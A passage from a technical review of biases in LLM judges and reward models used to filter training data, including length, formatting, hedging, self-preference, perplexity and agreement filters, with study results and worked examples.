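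Zhao and colleagues also compared the responses that each reward model selected from eight candidates. The ordinary model's picks averaged 148 tokens and the corrected model's 125. For the Gemma version, the averages were 179 and 123. Plots of the length distributions show that the corrected model chose more of the short responses, while ODIN, an earlier correction method, mainly replaced long responses with medium ones. When the reward models labeled preference pairs, the corrected model also left a smaller length gap between chosen and rejected responses. The paper does not give the average length of all the candidates, so readers cannot tell how far either model's picks departed from the raw output.

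The bias carries over into models trained on the selected data. Zhao and colleagues used the reward models to label pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. The model trained on the ordinary reward model's labels wrote 254 tokens per response, compared with 174 for the one trained on the corrected labels.

An older experiment found a larger difference. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 700,000 preference pairs, in which the chosen response was the longer one about 60% of the time. With eight candidates per prompt, an ordinary reward model's picks averaged 3,072 characters, and a corrected model's averaged 1,770. Increasing the number of candidates to 64 did not make the ordinary model's picks any longer. That fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that reward scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens,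 then leveled off and sometimes fell slightly.

If a pipeline applies a correctness check and then a reward threshold, the check could remove the longest reasoning and the threshold could remove the shortest correct answers. The range of lengths would then narrow, but the average might barely change.

### When the longer answer is better

Longer responses sometimes contain useful detail rather than padding. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers, especially to open-ended questions, and sometimes ask for them. A filter that ignored length completely could discard a thorough explanation in favor of a vague one. Liu and colleagues argue formally that if quality and length always rise together in the training data, no reward model can learn from that data alone which of the two people were responding to.

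Length-controlled scoring is an attempt to separate them. Its best-known use is in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The length-controlled version fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from several variables, including length. In simplified form,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \beta\, g(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

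where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, $q$ is the estimated quality of each model, and $g$ is a function of the difference in response length $\ell$. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the judge would prefer A if both responses were equally long.

Adjusting win rates for length can reverse a ranking. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train one model with an ordinary reward model and another with ODIN. The first averaged 2,416 characters per response and won 41.1% of its comparisons, while the second averaged 1,559 characters and won 37.1%. After the adjustment, their win rates were 33.5% and 48.3%, respectively.

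This method also has a drawback. If a response is longer because it contains something useful, holding length constant removes some of the credit for that content along with the credit for padding. But the extra length in these experiments does not seem to have been very useful. In both studies, the responses that the corrected reward model selected from eight candidates were shorter and still had a higher win rate before any adjustment, at 76.4% compared with 73.8% for Zhao and colleagues, and 53.2% compared with 50.1% for Liu and colleagues. GPT-4 tends to favor longer responses, so the comparison was probably biased against the shorter ones.

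AlpacaEval's adjustment compares whole models, whereas a filter has to score individual examples. The simplest equivalent is a fixed penalty per token, subtracted from the reward. This did little in tests by Zhao and colleagues. With their first base model, the length-controlled win rate after DPO was 57.7% with the penalty and 58.6% without it. A fixed penalty poorly fits a bias that is strong in short responses and weak in long ones. Their own method trains a small second model to learn how reward varies with length, then trains the reward model to make its scores as unrelated as possible to that model's predictions. The win rate with this method was 62.2%.

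### Formatting

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because an editor can remove it without changing the words. Zhang and colleagues took responses that contained a given feature, removed it, and had judges and reward models choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature, and an unbiased judge should have chosen each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.8%, and the one with a list 75.8%. The emoji preference seems to originate with the judge, since human choices in the preference datasets showed no comparable pattern.

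A small amount of data can teach a reward model to prefer certain formatting. Zhang and colleagues started with up to 71,600 preference pairs and removed every pair that contained the feature they were studying. A reward model trained on the rest chose bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0% of the time. The team then added pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted version always marked as better. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most, the preference for bold text rose to 88.0%. The same proportion of list pairs raised the preference for lists to 77.5%, and 0.14% raised it to 71.5%.

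These conditions were ideal for implanting a bias because the added pairs all favored the same kind of response, and the team had deleted any examples that might have contradicted them. In ordinary data, some formatted responses lose to plain ones, so an accidental bias should need more than 500 pairs to develop. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can acquire a strong preference from a part of the dataset too small for most quality checks to detect.

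Zhang and colleagues also found that the bias carried over to the trained language models. They used the reward models to label responses for DPO, and all the resulting models used more bold text and lists than before, including the one trained with the supposedly clean reward model. The increase was larger when the reward model was more biased toward this formatting, and larger again with methods that keep generating new responses for the same reward model to score.

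Removing the affected data did not work well. Deleting every pair in which a response contained bold text or a list removed 57% of the dataset, and accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Without a random sample of the same size for comparison, it's hard to say how much of the drop came from having less data. Penalizing the correlation between the reward and the amount of formatting during training worked better. The best version brought both preferences close to 50% and kept accuracy at 72.8%.

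### Hedged answers

Judges can respond to tone in the same way. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether a judge's verdict changes when an answer sounds more or less certain. Its main part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, each already marked by people as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each answer, one with a phrase such as "I am confident that" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Human annotators then checked the wording. The facts stayed the same, and the judge also received the reference answer, so it could assess accuracy without relying on the hedge.

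The table below gives the share of correct answers that each judge accepted, for answers originally written by GPT-4:

| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges accepted hedged answers less often, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted them slightly more often. The size of the penalty varied greatly and didn't simply follow the judges' ability. It also depended on who had written the answer. GPT-4o's acceptance fell by only 6.6 points for answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Expressions of confidence did not help either, and most judges accepted plain statements most often. When nine people judged a sample of 100 answers, their accuracy was 87.3% for plain wording and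 87.0% for hedged wording.

In another part of the benchmark, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when neither response was hedged and 88.3% when only the correct one was. The penalty could be much larger when the two responses were closer in quality. In a separate test, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, this fell to 22.8%.

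These judges are now old. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a somewhat newer group with JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve biases. Seven concern the writing: length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery of the user, emotional tone and concrete detail. The others concern the order of the responses, claims about what most people prefer, a phrase that makes the second response look like a correction of the first, and mentions of the writer's gender or race.

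For the seven writing biases, Zhou and colleagues started with pairs that people had ranked. A language model rewrote the worse response to include the feature and the better one to weaken or remove it. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rechecked each pair, and the team dropped those on which it no longer agreed with the human ranking. The benchmark measures how many of a judge's correct verdicts become wrong after the change. These are the results for five of the more robust judges, the last of which is a reward model that scores responses separately and so has no order effect:

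| Judge | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness | Authority | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 5.8% | 25.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 3.6% | – |

Across all 18 judges, Zhou and colleagues found that length, order and formatting biases were the most persistent. Assertiveness was a smaller problem for these five judges than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which reversed 35.3% of its correct verdicts. Some small models trained specifically as judges did far worse, and Prometheus-7B-V2.0 reversed 68.4%. The newest judges in the study date from 2025, so the results don't show which biases remain in models released in 2026. Length and formatting are the biases a developer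 should check first.

Some of these reversals are noise. If a judge's verdict on a pair is close, almost any rewording may reverse it, and some wrong verdicts will become right. Over all twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. The difference of 93 is too large to be chance but much smaller than 384. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, which is clear evidence of bias.

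The check by Gemini 2.5 Pro could have the opposite effect and make some biases look smaller. It reduced the length test from 500 pairs to 291 and the assertiveness test from 500 to 351. Some of the discarded pairs presumably really did differ in quality. Gemini may have rejected others because it was biased toward the longer or more assertive response, so the benchmark may have lost the pairs that would mislead similar judges.

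### How a filter could teach overconfidence

Suppose a user asks when jelly beans became associated with Easter, and the generator responds that it isn't certain but thinks it was in the 1930s, which matches the reference answer. A judge scores responses from 1 to 10, and the pipeline keeps those that score at least 8. If the response would have scored 8.5 without the hedge and the judge deducts one point for it, the response scores 7.5 and the filter discards it. A more detailed answer that would have scored 9.5 without a hedge still scores 8.5 after the same deduction, so the filter keeps it. A small penalty can therefore remove an answer from the training data, but only if the answer would otherwise have scored just above the cutoff.

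If a pipeline keeps only the best of several responses, it drops a hedged response whenever an equally good unhedged one is available. A pipeline that builds preference pairs may instead use the hedged response as the rejected half of a pair, which is potentially worse than deleting it because training then pushes the model away from the hedge.

EMBER's measured acceptance rates allow a rough estimate of how many hedged answers a dataset would lose. Suppose a model answers 600 questions plainly and gets 90% right, then hedges on another 400 and gets 50% right. A perfect correctness check keeps 540 plain answers and 200 hedged ones, so the hedged share falls from 40% to 27%. If GPT-4o then judges the correct answers and accepts them at the rates in the table above, about 501 plain and 147 hedged answers remain, and the hedged share falls to 23%.

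In this example, the correctness check causes most of the loss, because hedged answers are wrong more often. Hedges were useful in the original data because 50% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 10% of plain ones. After the check, all the remaining answers are correct, whether hedged or not, so a model can't learn from them when to hedge.

EMBER tested only judges and did not train a model on the answers that passed. We can only infer that a model trained on those answers would hedge less. The inference is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with bold text and lists, where biased data produced a biased reward model, which then changed the outputs. A model that hedged less would not necessarily be overconfident, meaning more certain than its accuracy justifies. To test for overconfidence, an experiment would have to measure both expressed certainty and accuracy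 before and after training. A model that initially hedged on everything might even become better calibrated by losing some hedges.

It can also be reasonable for a judge with no reference answer to penalize hedging somewhat. If a model hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, as in the example above, a hedge is evidence about accuracy, and a judge that uses it will make fewer mistakes. But the filter would then remove correct answers to the questions on which the model was least certain, where users most need it to express doubt honestly.

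## Judges that prefer familiar text

In many pipelines, the model that writes the training examples also judges them, or a closely related model does. The judge may then favor text because it resembles its own writing, in addition to any preference for length or tone. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model's outputs may deserve their high scores.

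### Why a raw score gap proves little

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge pairs of responses to 194 prompts. A family is a group of related models from one developer. Each judge compared every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own responses, so the experiment measured family preference rather than self-preference, but both pose the same measurement problem.

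The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's responses a win rate 7.6 points higher than the other three judges did. Counting ties as half, the Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 62.0%, compared with 54.4% from the other judges, and the Yi judge gave Yi responses 49.7%, compared with 42.1%. Yi's bias doesn't show up when its judge's score for Yi is compared with its average score for the other families (50.1%), because Yi's responses were the weakest of the four. The same comparison makes the Qwen judge look biased, since it gave the other families only 46.0% on average.

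Awuni and colleagues express this with a simple model. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average win rate that judge $j$ gives to family $c$:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is the family's general strength, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support it gets from this judge. Each term sums to zero over the four families, so its average over the other three is minus one third of its value for the judge's own family. The gap between a judge's own family $f$ and the average of the other three is $\frac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, which mixes strength with bias. Comparing different judges' support for the same family removes $b_f$ and leaves $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$.

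In these data, the first measure correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the family. The second was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and remained positive after controlling for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons. All four families date from 2024, so the sizes may differ for current judges.

### Recognition, familiarity and similarity

Researchers have proposed several causes for judges' preference for their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) attributed the preference to low perplexity. On this account, a judge favors its own text because the text is predictable, and would favor equally predictable text from anyone. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) summarize both arguments in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional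 Bias in LLM Judges*. Goel and colleagues (2025), cited by Awuni and colleagues, found that judges favor models that function similarly to them.

These explanations predict different results. If recognition is the cause, telling a judge that it wrote a text should raise the score it gives, whoever wrote it. If perplexity is the cause, the preference should disappear when the texts are equally predictable. If similarity is the cause, the preference should extend to text from related models and to mistakes the judge would have made itself.

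### How much survives better controls

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, examined cases in which the judge's own response was worse than a competing one. Earlier studies had counted a judge's mistaken votes for its own response as self-preference. But a judge that couldn't answer a question may also struggle to judge the answers. The team therefore replaced the judge's response with one from another model that had lost to the same competitor, and measured how much the judge's vote changed.

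They reran four earlier studies this way, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the new baseline. In their rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior news summaries than for other models' inferior summaries.

The average is small, but judges differ widely. The table gives results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The middle column is the first column minus the last.

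| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | 39.8% | −5.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 42.3% | 0.9 |

The excess was larger for the bigger model in each family, and developers tend to choose large models as judges. The two largest figures are based on only 58 and 50 questions, because those models gave few wrong answers.

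Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether objective criteria remove self-preference bias. Their judges answered specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program would pass a particular test, and the team ran the tests to check the answers. When code failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly said it would pass 38.0% of the time if the code was its own, compared with 1.9% if it came from an unrelated model family. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 29.7% for its own code and 16.6% for code from other families, while Gemma 3 27B showed almost no difference. The bias was much weaker on IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as "no commas".

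GPT-5's failures were rarer and probably subtler, which would make them harder to catch. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. On 209 tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet's code had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code. Subtle and obvious bugs can cause the same test to fail, so even this comparison isn't perfectly matched.

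Another result from the same experiment is hard to explain by self-recognition. The published ratios imply that GPT-oss-120B, a smaller OpenAI model, wrongly passed about 30% of GPT-5's failed tests, compared with 20% of its own. If it mainly favored code it recognized as its own, it should have wrongly passed a larger share of its own failed tests. More likely, GPT-5's bugs were harder to see, or the two models miss the same kinds of bugs.

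### Testing the explanations

Pombal and colleagues also tested perplexity and recognition directly, using the nine judges with public weights. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, judges were 1.48 times as likely to overrate their own failing code. The ratio was 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 0.94 on IFEval. Perplexity therefore does not seem to explain the whole effect for code. But the evidence is limited, because a judge's own text may still be more predictable than other text within the same quarter.

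To test recognition, the researchers asked each judge whether it had written the output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. On IFEval, the two ratios were close, at 1.16 and 1.09. These results show only a correlation. A judge might claim code as its own because the code looks good, so approval could be causing the apparent recognition.

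Familiarity had a larger role in the open-ended responses that Awuni and colleagues studied. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, with a perplexity of roughly 2 compared with 4 for other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. Familiarity did not necessarily cause that share of the effect, because predictable text may also have other qualities that judges favor. A measure of similarity in meaning and style had no predictive value.

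Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose from a list of 200 story elements 20 that would work well together. The same models then scored the selections without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

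When the team then added labels, selections marked as the judge's own scored about 4.9 and those marked as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Believed authorship can therefore bias a judge, even though the same judges showed no overall preference for their own work without labels. The selections contained some clues to their source, since a simple classifier identified it 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but ordinary prose contains many more.

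Some judges may be biased against their own responses. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Of 20 judges, eight favored their own responses, nine favored other models' responses, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own response in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

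These figures may partly reflect a response style that most judges like. The baseline was how often the same judge chose one outside model over another, so such a style would raise LongCat's figure even if LongCat were impartial. Equal scores from GPT-5 and Gemini reduce this problem but don't remove it. As with Qwen and Yi, the better test is whether other judges choose LongCat's responses less often than LongCat does.

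### What perplexity filters remove

Some pipelines select for familiarity explicitly, by setting limits on perplexity. For a response of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to each token after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the tokens a probability of one half on average, using the geometric mean. The number belongs to the pair of text and model, so changing the scoring model changes which examples pass.

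A developer can keep only low-perplexity text, only high-perplexity text, or a band in the middle:

| Text kept | Faults removed | Sound text at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity | Garbled characters, random changes of language | Dialects, specialist notation, rare names, human writing |
| High perplexity | Endless repetition, boilerplate | Standard definitions, routine code, conventional short answers |
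| Middle band | Both groups of faults | Both groups of sound text |

A filter that keeps only the most predictable text also keeps a response that repeats one sentence over and over, and a filter that keeps only the least predictable text also keeps random characters. This is a good reason to cut both extremes, as Fang and colleagues did with their safety queries in *GR-SAP*. But cutting both extremes also discards the good text there.

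Another problem is that averaging over tokens makes a surprising token count for less in a longer response. Suppose a response contains one surprising token with a probability of 1%, and every other token has a probability of 90%. If the response is 10 tokens long, its perplexity is 1.74. If it is 100 tokens long, its perplexity is 1.16. A cutoff of 1.5 rejects the short response and keeps the long one. If the surprising token is an obscure but correct name in the short response and a false date in the long one, the filter makes the wrong decision both times.

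Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured how much perplexity depends on who wrote the text. Llama 3.1 8B's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own responses, 2.60 on those of other models of similar size, and 7.04 on responses written by people. A filter that used this model and set a maximum perplexity of 5 would therefore reject more than half of the human responses but keep more than half of the other models' responses. A maximum of 2 would also reject more than half of the other models' responses.

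These groups differ in length as well as authorship. The human responses were about a third as long on average, and the first tokens of a response are often the hardest to predict. A perplexity limit may therefore reject some human responses because they are short.

### When the judge and the generator are related

A related judge's effect on a dataset depends on how the pipeline selects responses. If several generators compete on each prompt, models related to the judge gain a larger share of the dataset. Awuni and colleagues found that these models had an average advantage of 6.7 percentage points. If outside judges split evenly between two generators, a judge related to one would choose its responses about 57% of the time. The dataset would then contain more of that model family's phrasing and habits.

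When a judge keeps the best of several responses from the same generator, authorship gives none of them an advantage, but some will still be more predictable than others. A judge that favors familiar text will tend to choose the generator's most typical wording, so the dataset can lose variety even though its source hasn't changed.

With a fixed threshold, a judge that is lenient toward a related generator accepts more of its responses and can let more errors through. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are wrong, and two judges each accept 95% of the correct ones. A related judge that accepts 40% of the wrong responses leaves 40 errors among 895 kept responses, or 4.5%. An unrelated judge that accepts 10% of them leaves 10 errors among 865, or 1.2%.

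Errors that pass the judge are also hard to detect later. If the generator and the judge both get a rule wrong, the generator will repeat the mistake and the judge will accept it each time, so running the same judge again won't help. The kept answers may look unusually consistent because they share the same mistake, and a model trained on them could learn it as a pattern.

For filtering, the uncorrected error rates in Roytburg and colleagues' study matter as much as the corrected ones. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers on MMLU an average vote of 62%. Only 19 percentage points of this came from favoring its own answers, but a wrong answer does the same damage to a training set whether the judge accepted it out of bias or ignorance. Using one model as both generator and judge makes ignorance more likely, because the wrong responses come from the questions that the model couldn't answer.

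These consequences for training data are mostly inferences. The self-preference tests described here all measured judges' verdicts, not the contents of a filtered dataset or the behavior of a model trained on it. Awuni and colleagues explicitly limit their study to evaluation, and Pombal and colleagues leave reward models to future work. The closest evidence is about data generation. Dawei Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Pombal and colleagues, found that judges can favor models trained on data the judges themselves generated. A direct test would give the same pool of examples to a related and an unrelated judge, have each keep the same number, and compare what remains.

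### The case for familiar responses

Familiar text may sometimes be better training data. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training response by adjusting the score $z$ that the model assigns to it. The size of the push on that score depends on the token's current probability $p$:

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p$$

Based on the medians for Llama 3.1 8B, a typical token has a probability of about 0.76 in the model's own text and 0.14 in human text, so the push is about 0.24 for the model's text and 0.86 for human text. Smaller changes should be less likely to disrupt what the model already does well. If two responses contain the same correct solution, more of the training on the one in familiar wording goes toward the solution rather than the style.

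Schaffelder and Gatt's results fit this argument. They fine-tuned Llama models on either human or generated responses, then asked them harmful questions. Both kinds of data weakened the models' refusals, but human data also tended to lower the quality of the answers, while generated data preserved it. Familiarity may explain this difference, but the human responses were also much shorter and may have been worse examples.

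However, training text can be too familiar, because a model learns almost nothing from a response it would already produce with near certainty. In the same study, models trained on text from several sources predicted new human writing better than models trained on text from Llama alone. The 8-billion-parameter model's outputs became slightly more predictable after it trained on its own text, with average perplexity falling from 1.30 to 1.26. After it trained on text from several small models, average perplexity rose to 1.38.

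A developer can get some of the benefit without discarding rare prompts by collecting several correct responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity. As with any best-of-n selection, every prompt with a correct response would stay in the dataset. This would still narrow the range of phrasing, but it would not remove a subject just because its vocabulary is unfamiliar.

### Unrelated judges and hidden authorship

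The most direct remedy is to choose a judge from a different model family than the generator. This works when the two families have different habits and make different mistakes, but separate families can still share both. Pombal and colleagues point out that many models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on each other's outputs.

A judge from an unrelated model family can also be worse than a model judging its own output. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failed tests, but Gemma 3 27B wrongly passed 51% of those from unrelated families. Qwen3 235B wrongly passed only about 8%, but its overall accuracy was just 65%. Most of the tests should have passed, so Qwen must have wrongly rejected nearly half of those. Developers should compare candidate judges on the same labeled sample of the generator's output, counting both the errors they accept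 and the good responses they reject. Combining judges from several families can also help, although they may still share errors.

Hiding authorship is easier. The experiment by Chae and colleagues is a reason to remove model names and phrases such as "your answer" from the judge's prompt. Asking a model to review its own draft in the same conversation effectively labels the draft as its own, so the review should take place in a new conversation. These changes remove the effect of the label but not the clues in the writing. Paraphrasing could hide more of those clues, but the paraphrasing model may add its own habits, and any rewriting can introduce errors.

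Longer reasoning does not seem to reliably reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before judging, and found no reduction in self-preference on IFEval. Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results when they asked judges to reason step by step, and self-preference increased in some Qwen models.

Changing what the judge is asked may help more. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better response on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then took the majority choice. They report that this reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. But Pombal and colleagues found that comparing two responses produced much more self-preference than scoring each one on its own. A developer who can score each response against specific criteria should therefore try that before switching to comparisons.

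## Agreement filters and the loss of ambiguous examples

An agreement filter keeps an example only if several verdicts on it match, so it needs no answer key. It removes many errors when right verdicts agree with each other and wrong ones vary. But people also disagree about examples that contain no error, and an agreement filter can discard those too.

### Two kinds of vote

The first kind of filter checks whether several responses from one model agree. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a judge for models that answer questions about images. For each question with a short answer, the team generated several responses with their model and kept the question only if at least five were identical. They then paired the majority answer with a different answer picked at random, and labeled the majority answer as the better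 of the two.

The effect of such a threshold depends on the number of samples and the number of plausible answers. Suppose the model answers each question eight times. If it has a 90% chance of giving the same answer each time, the question passes 99.5% of the time. If two answers are equally likely, perhaps because the question has two reasonable readings, the pass rate falls to 73%, and with three equally likely answers it falls to 26%. With nine samples, a yes-or-no question always passes, because one of the two answers must appear at least five times. A threshold that is strict for numerical questions can therefore have no effect on yes-or-no questions.

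In the second kind of agreement filter, several judges vote on the same example. A developer can keep an example only if all the judges agree, or delete it only if most of them object. The first rule removes many more contested examples.

### Three judges and a unanimity rule

Suppose three judges independently decide whether a response follows a policy, and the filter keeps the example only if all three give the same verdict. If each judge says yes with probability $q$, then

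$$P(\text{example survives}) = q^3+(1-q)^3 = 1-3q(1-q)$$

An example with $q=0.95$ survives 86% of the time, and one with $q=0.6$ survives 28% of the time. If contested examples with $q=0.6$ make up 20% of the pool and the rest have $q=0.95$, filtering reduces the contested share to 7.5%, or to below 3% with five judges. Under a unanimity rule, adding judges removes more of the contested examples.

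The contested examples that survive the filter have misleading labels. All three judges said yes on 21.6% of the contested examples and no on 6.4%, which together make up the 28% that survive. Nearly a quarter of the surviving examples therefore have a label that most judges would reject. The dataset records them all as unanimous, although a new panel of three would split 72% of the time.

Taking the majority verdict instead would keep every example, since three judges can't tie on a yes-or-no question. But unless the developer also stores the vote counts, an example that passed two to one would look the same as one that passed unanimously.

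### Judges that share mistakes

Real judges are rarely independent, even when they come from different model families. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that, with probability $\rho$, all three judges give one shared verdict, and otherwise they vote independently. The correlation between any two judges is then $\rho$, and

$$P(\text{example survives}) = \rho+(1-\rho)\,[1-3q(1-q)]$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the survival rate of the contested example rises from 28% to 64%. The dataset now contains more contested examples, but it is even harder to tell from their unanimous labels how contested they are.

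Correlation between judges also lets errors through. Suppose every example has a right answer and each judge is wrong 20% of the time. Three independent judges agree on 52% of the examples, and only 1.5% of those have the wrong label. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 76% of the examples, and 13.7% of those are wrong. The correlated panel is not much more accurate than a single judge, but a developer who tracked only the agreement rate would think it was better than the independent panel.

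### Why people disagree

A split vote may mean that someone made a mistake, or that the question is open to reasonable disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to distinguish these cases using human labels. They obtained the individual votes behind two preference datasets: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had only slight preferences or none. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

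The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the causes. A pair could have more than one. The most common were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

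Errors played a part in at most a quarter of the disagreements. This is a rough estimate, because three of the authors inferred the causes from 50 pairs per dataset, and their classifications agreed only moderately. A split vote also looks the same whether an annotator overlooked a false statement or preferred the writing. But even if errors played a part in twice as many disagreements, at least about half would have some other cause.

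Some of these disagreements are more valuable as training data than others. A filter probably does little harm by removing a pair on which people disagreed about length. Disagreements caused by underspecified prompts matter more. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. Both are reasonable, and a model could learn from prompts like this to ask what the user wants. Judges can also disagree because two written principles conflict, and those examples may be the most useful for alignment.

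Some developers already apply agreement filters to human labels. The public version of HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs because its creators left out those with high disagreement, so a reward model that uses it is trained on fewer contested pairs than the annotators labeled.

### How models treat contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to two responses when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models instead give these diverging pairs score gaps about as large as those for pairs on which people agree. They tested whether a small gap could identify diverging pairs, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and the standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

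Language-model judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, the judge declared a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2, the judge was only slightly less decisive when people disagreed, declaring a winner in 57.3% of diverging pairs and 64.6% of pairs on which people agreed.

The judge also consistently favored one type of response. When people disagreed about whether complying with a request or refusing it was better, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. For underspecified prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. If several judges share these preferences, they will often agree on examples that people disagree about. The filter would then keep those examples but represent only one side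 of the disagreement.

### What two filter judges removed

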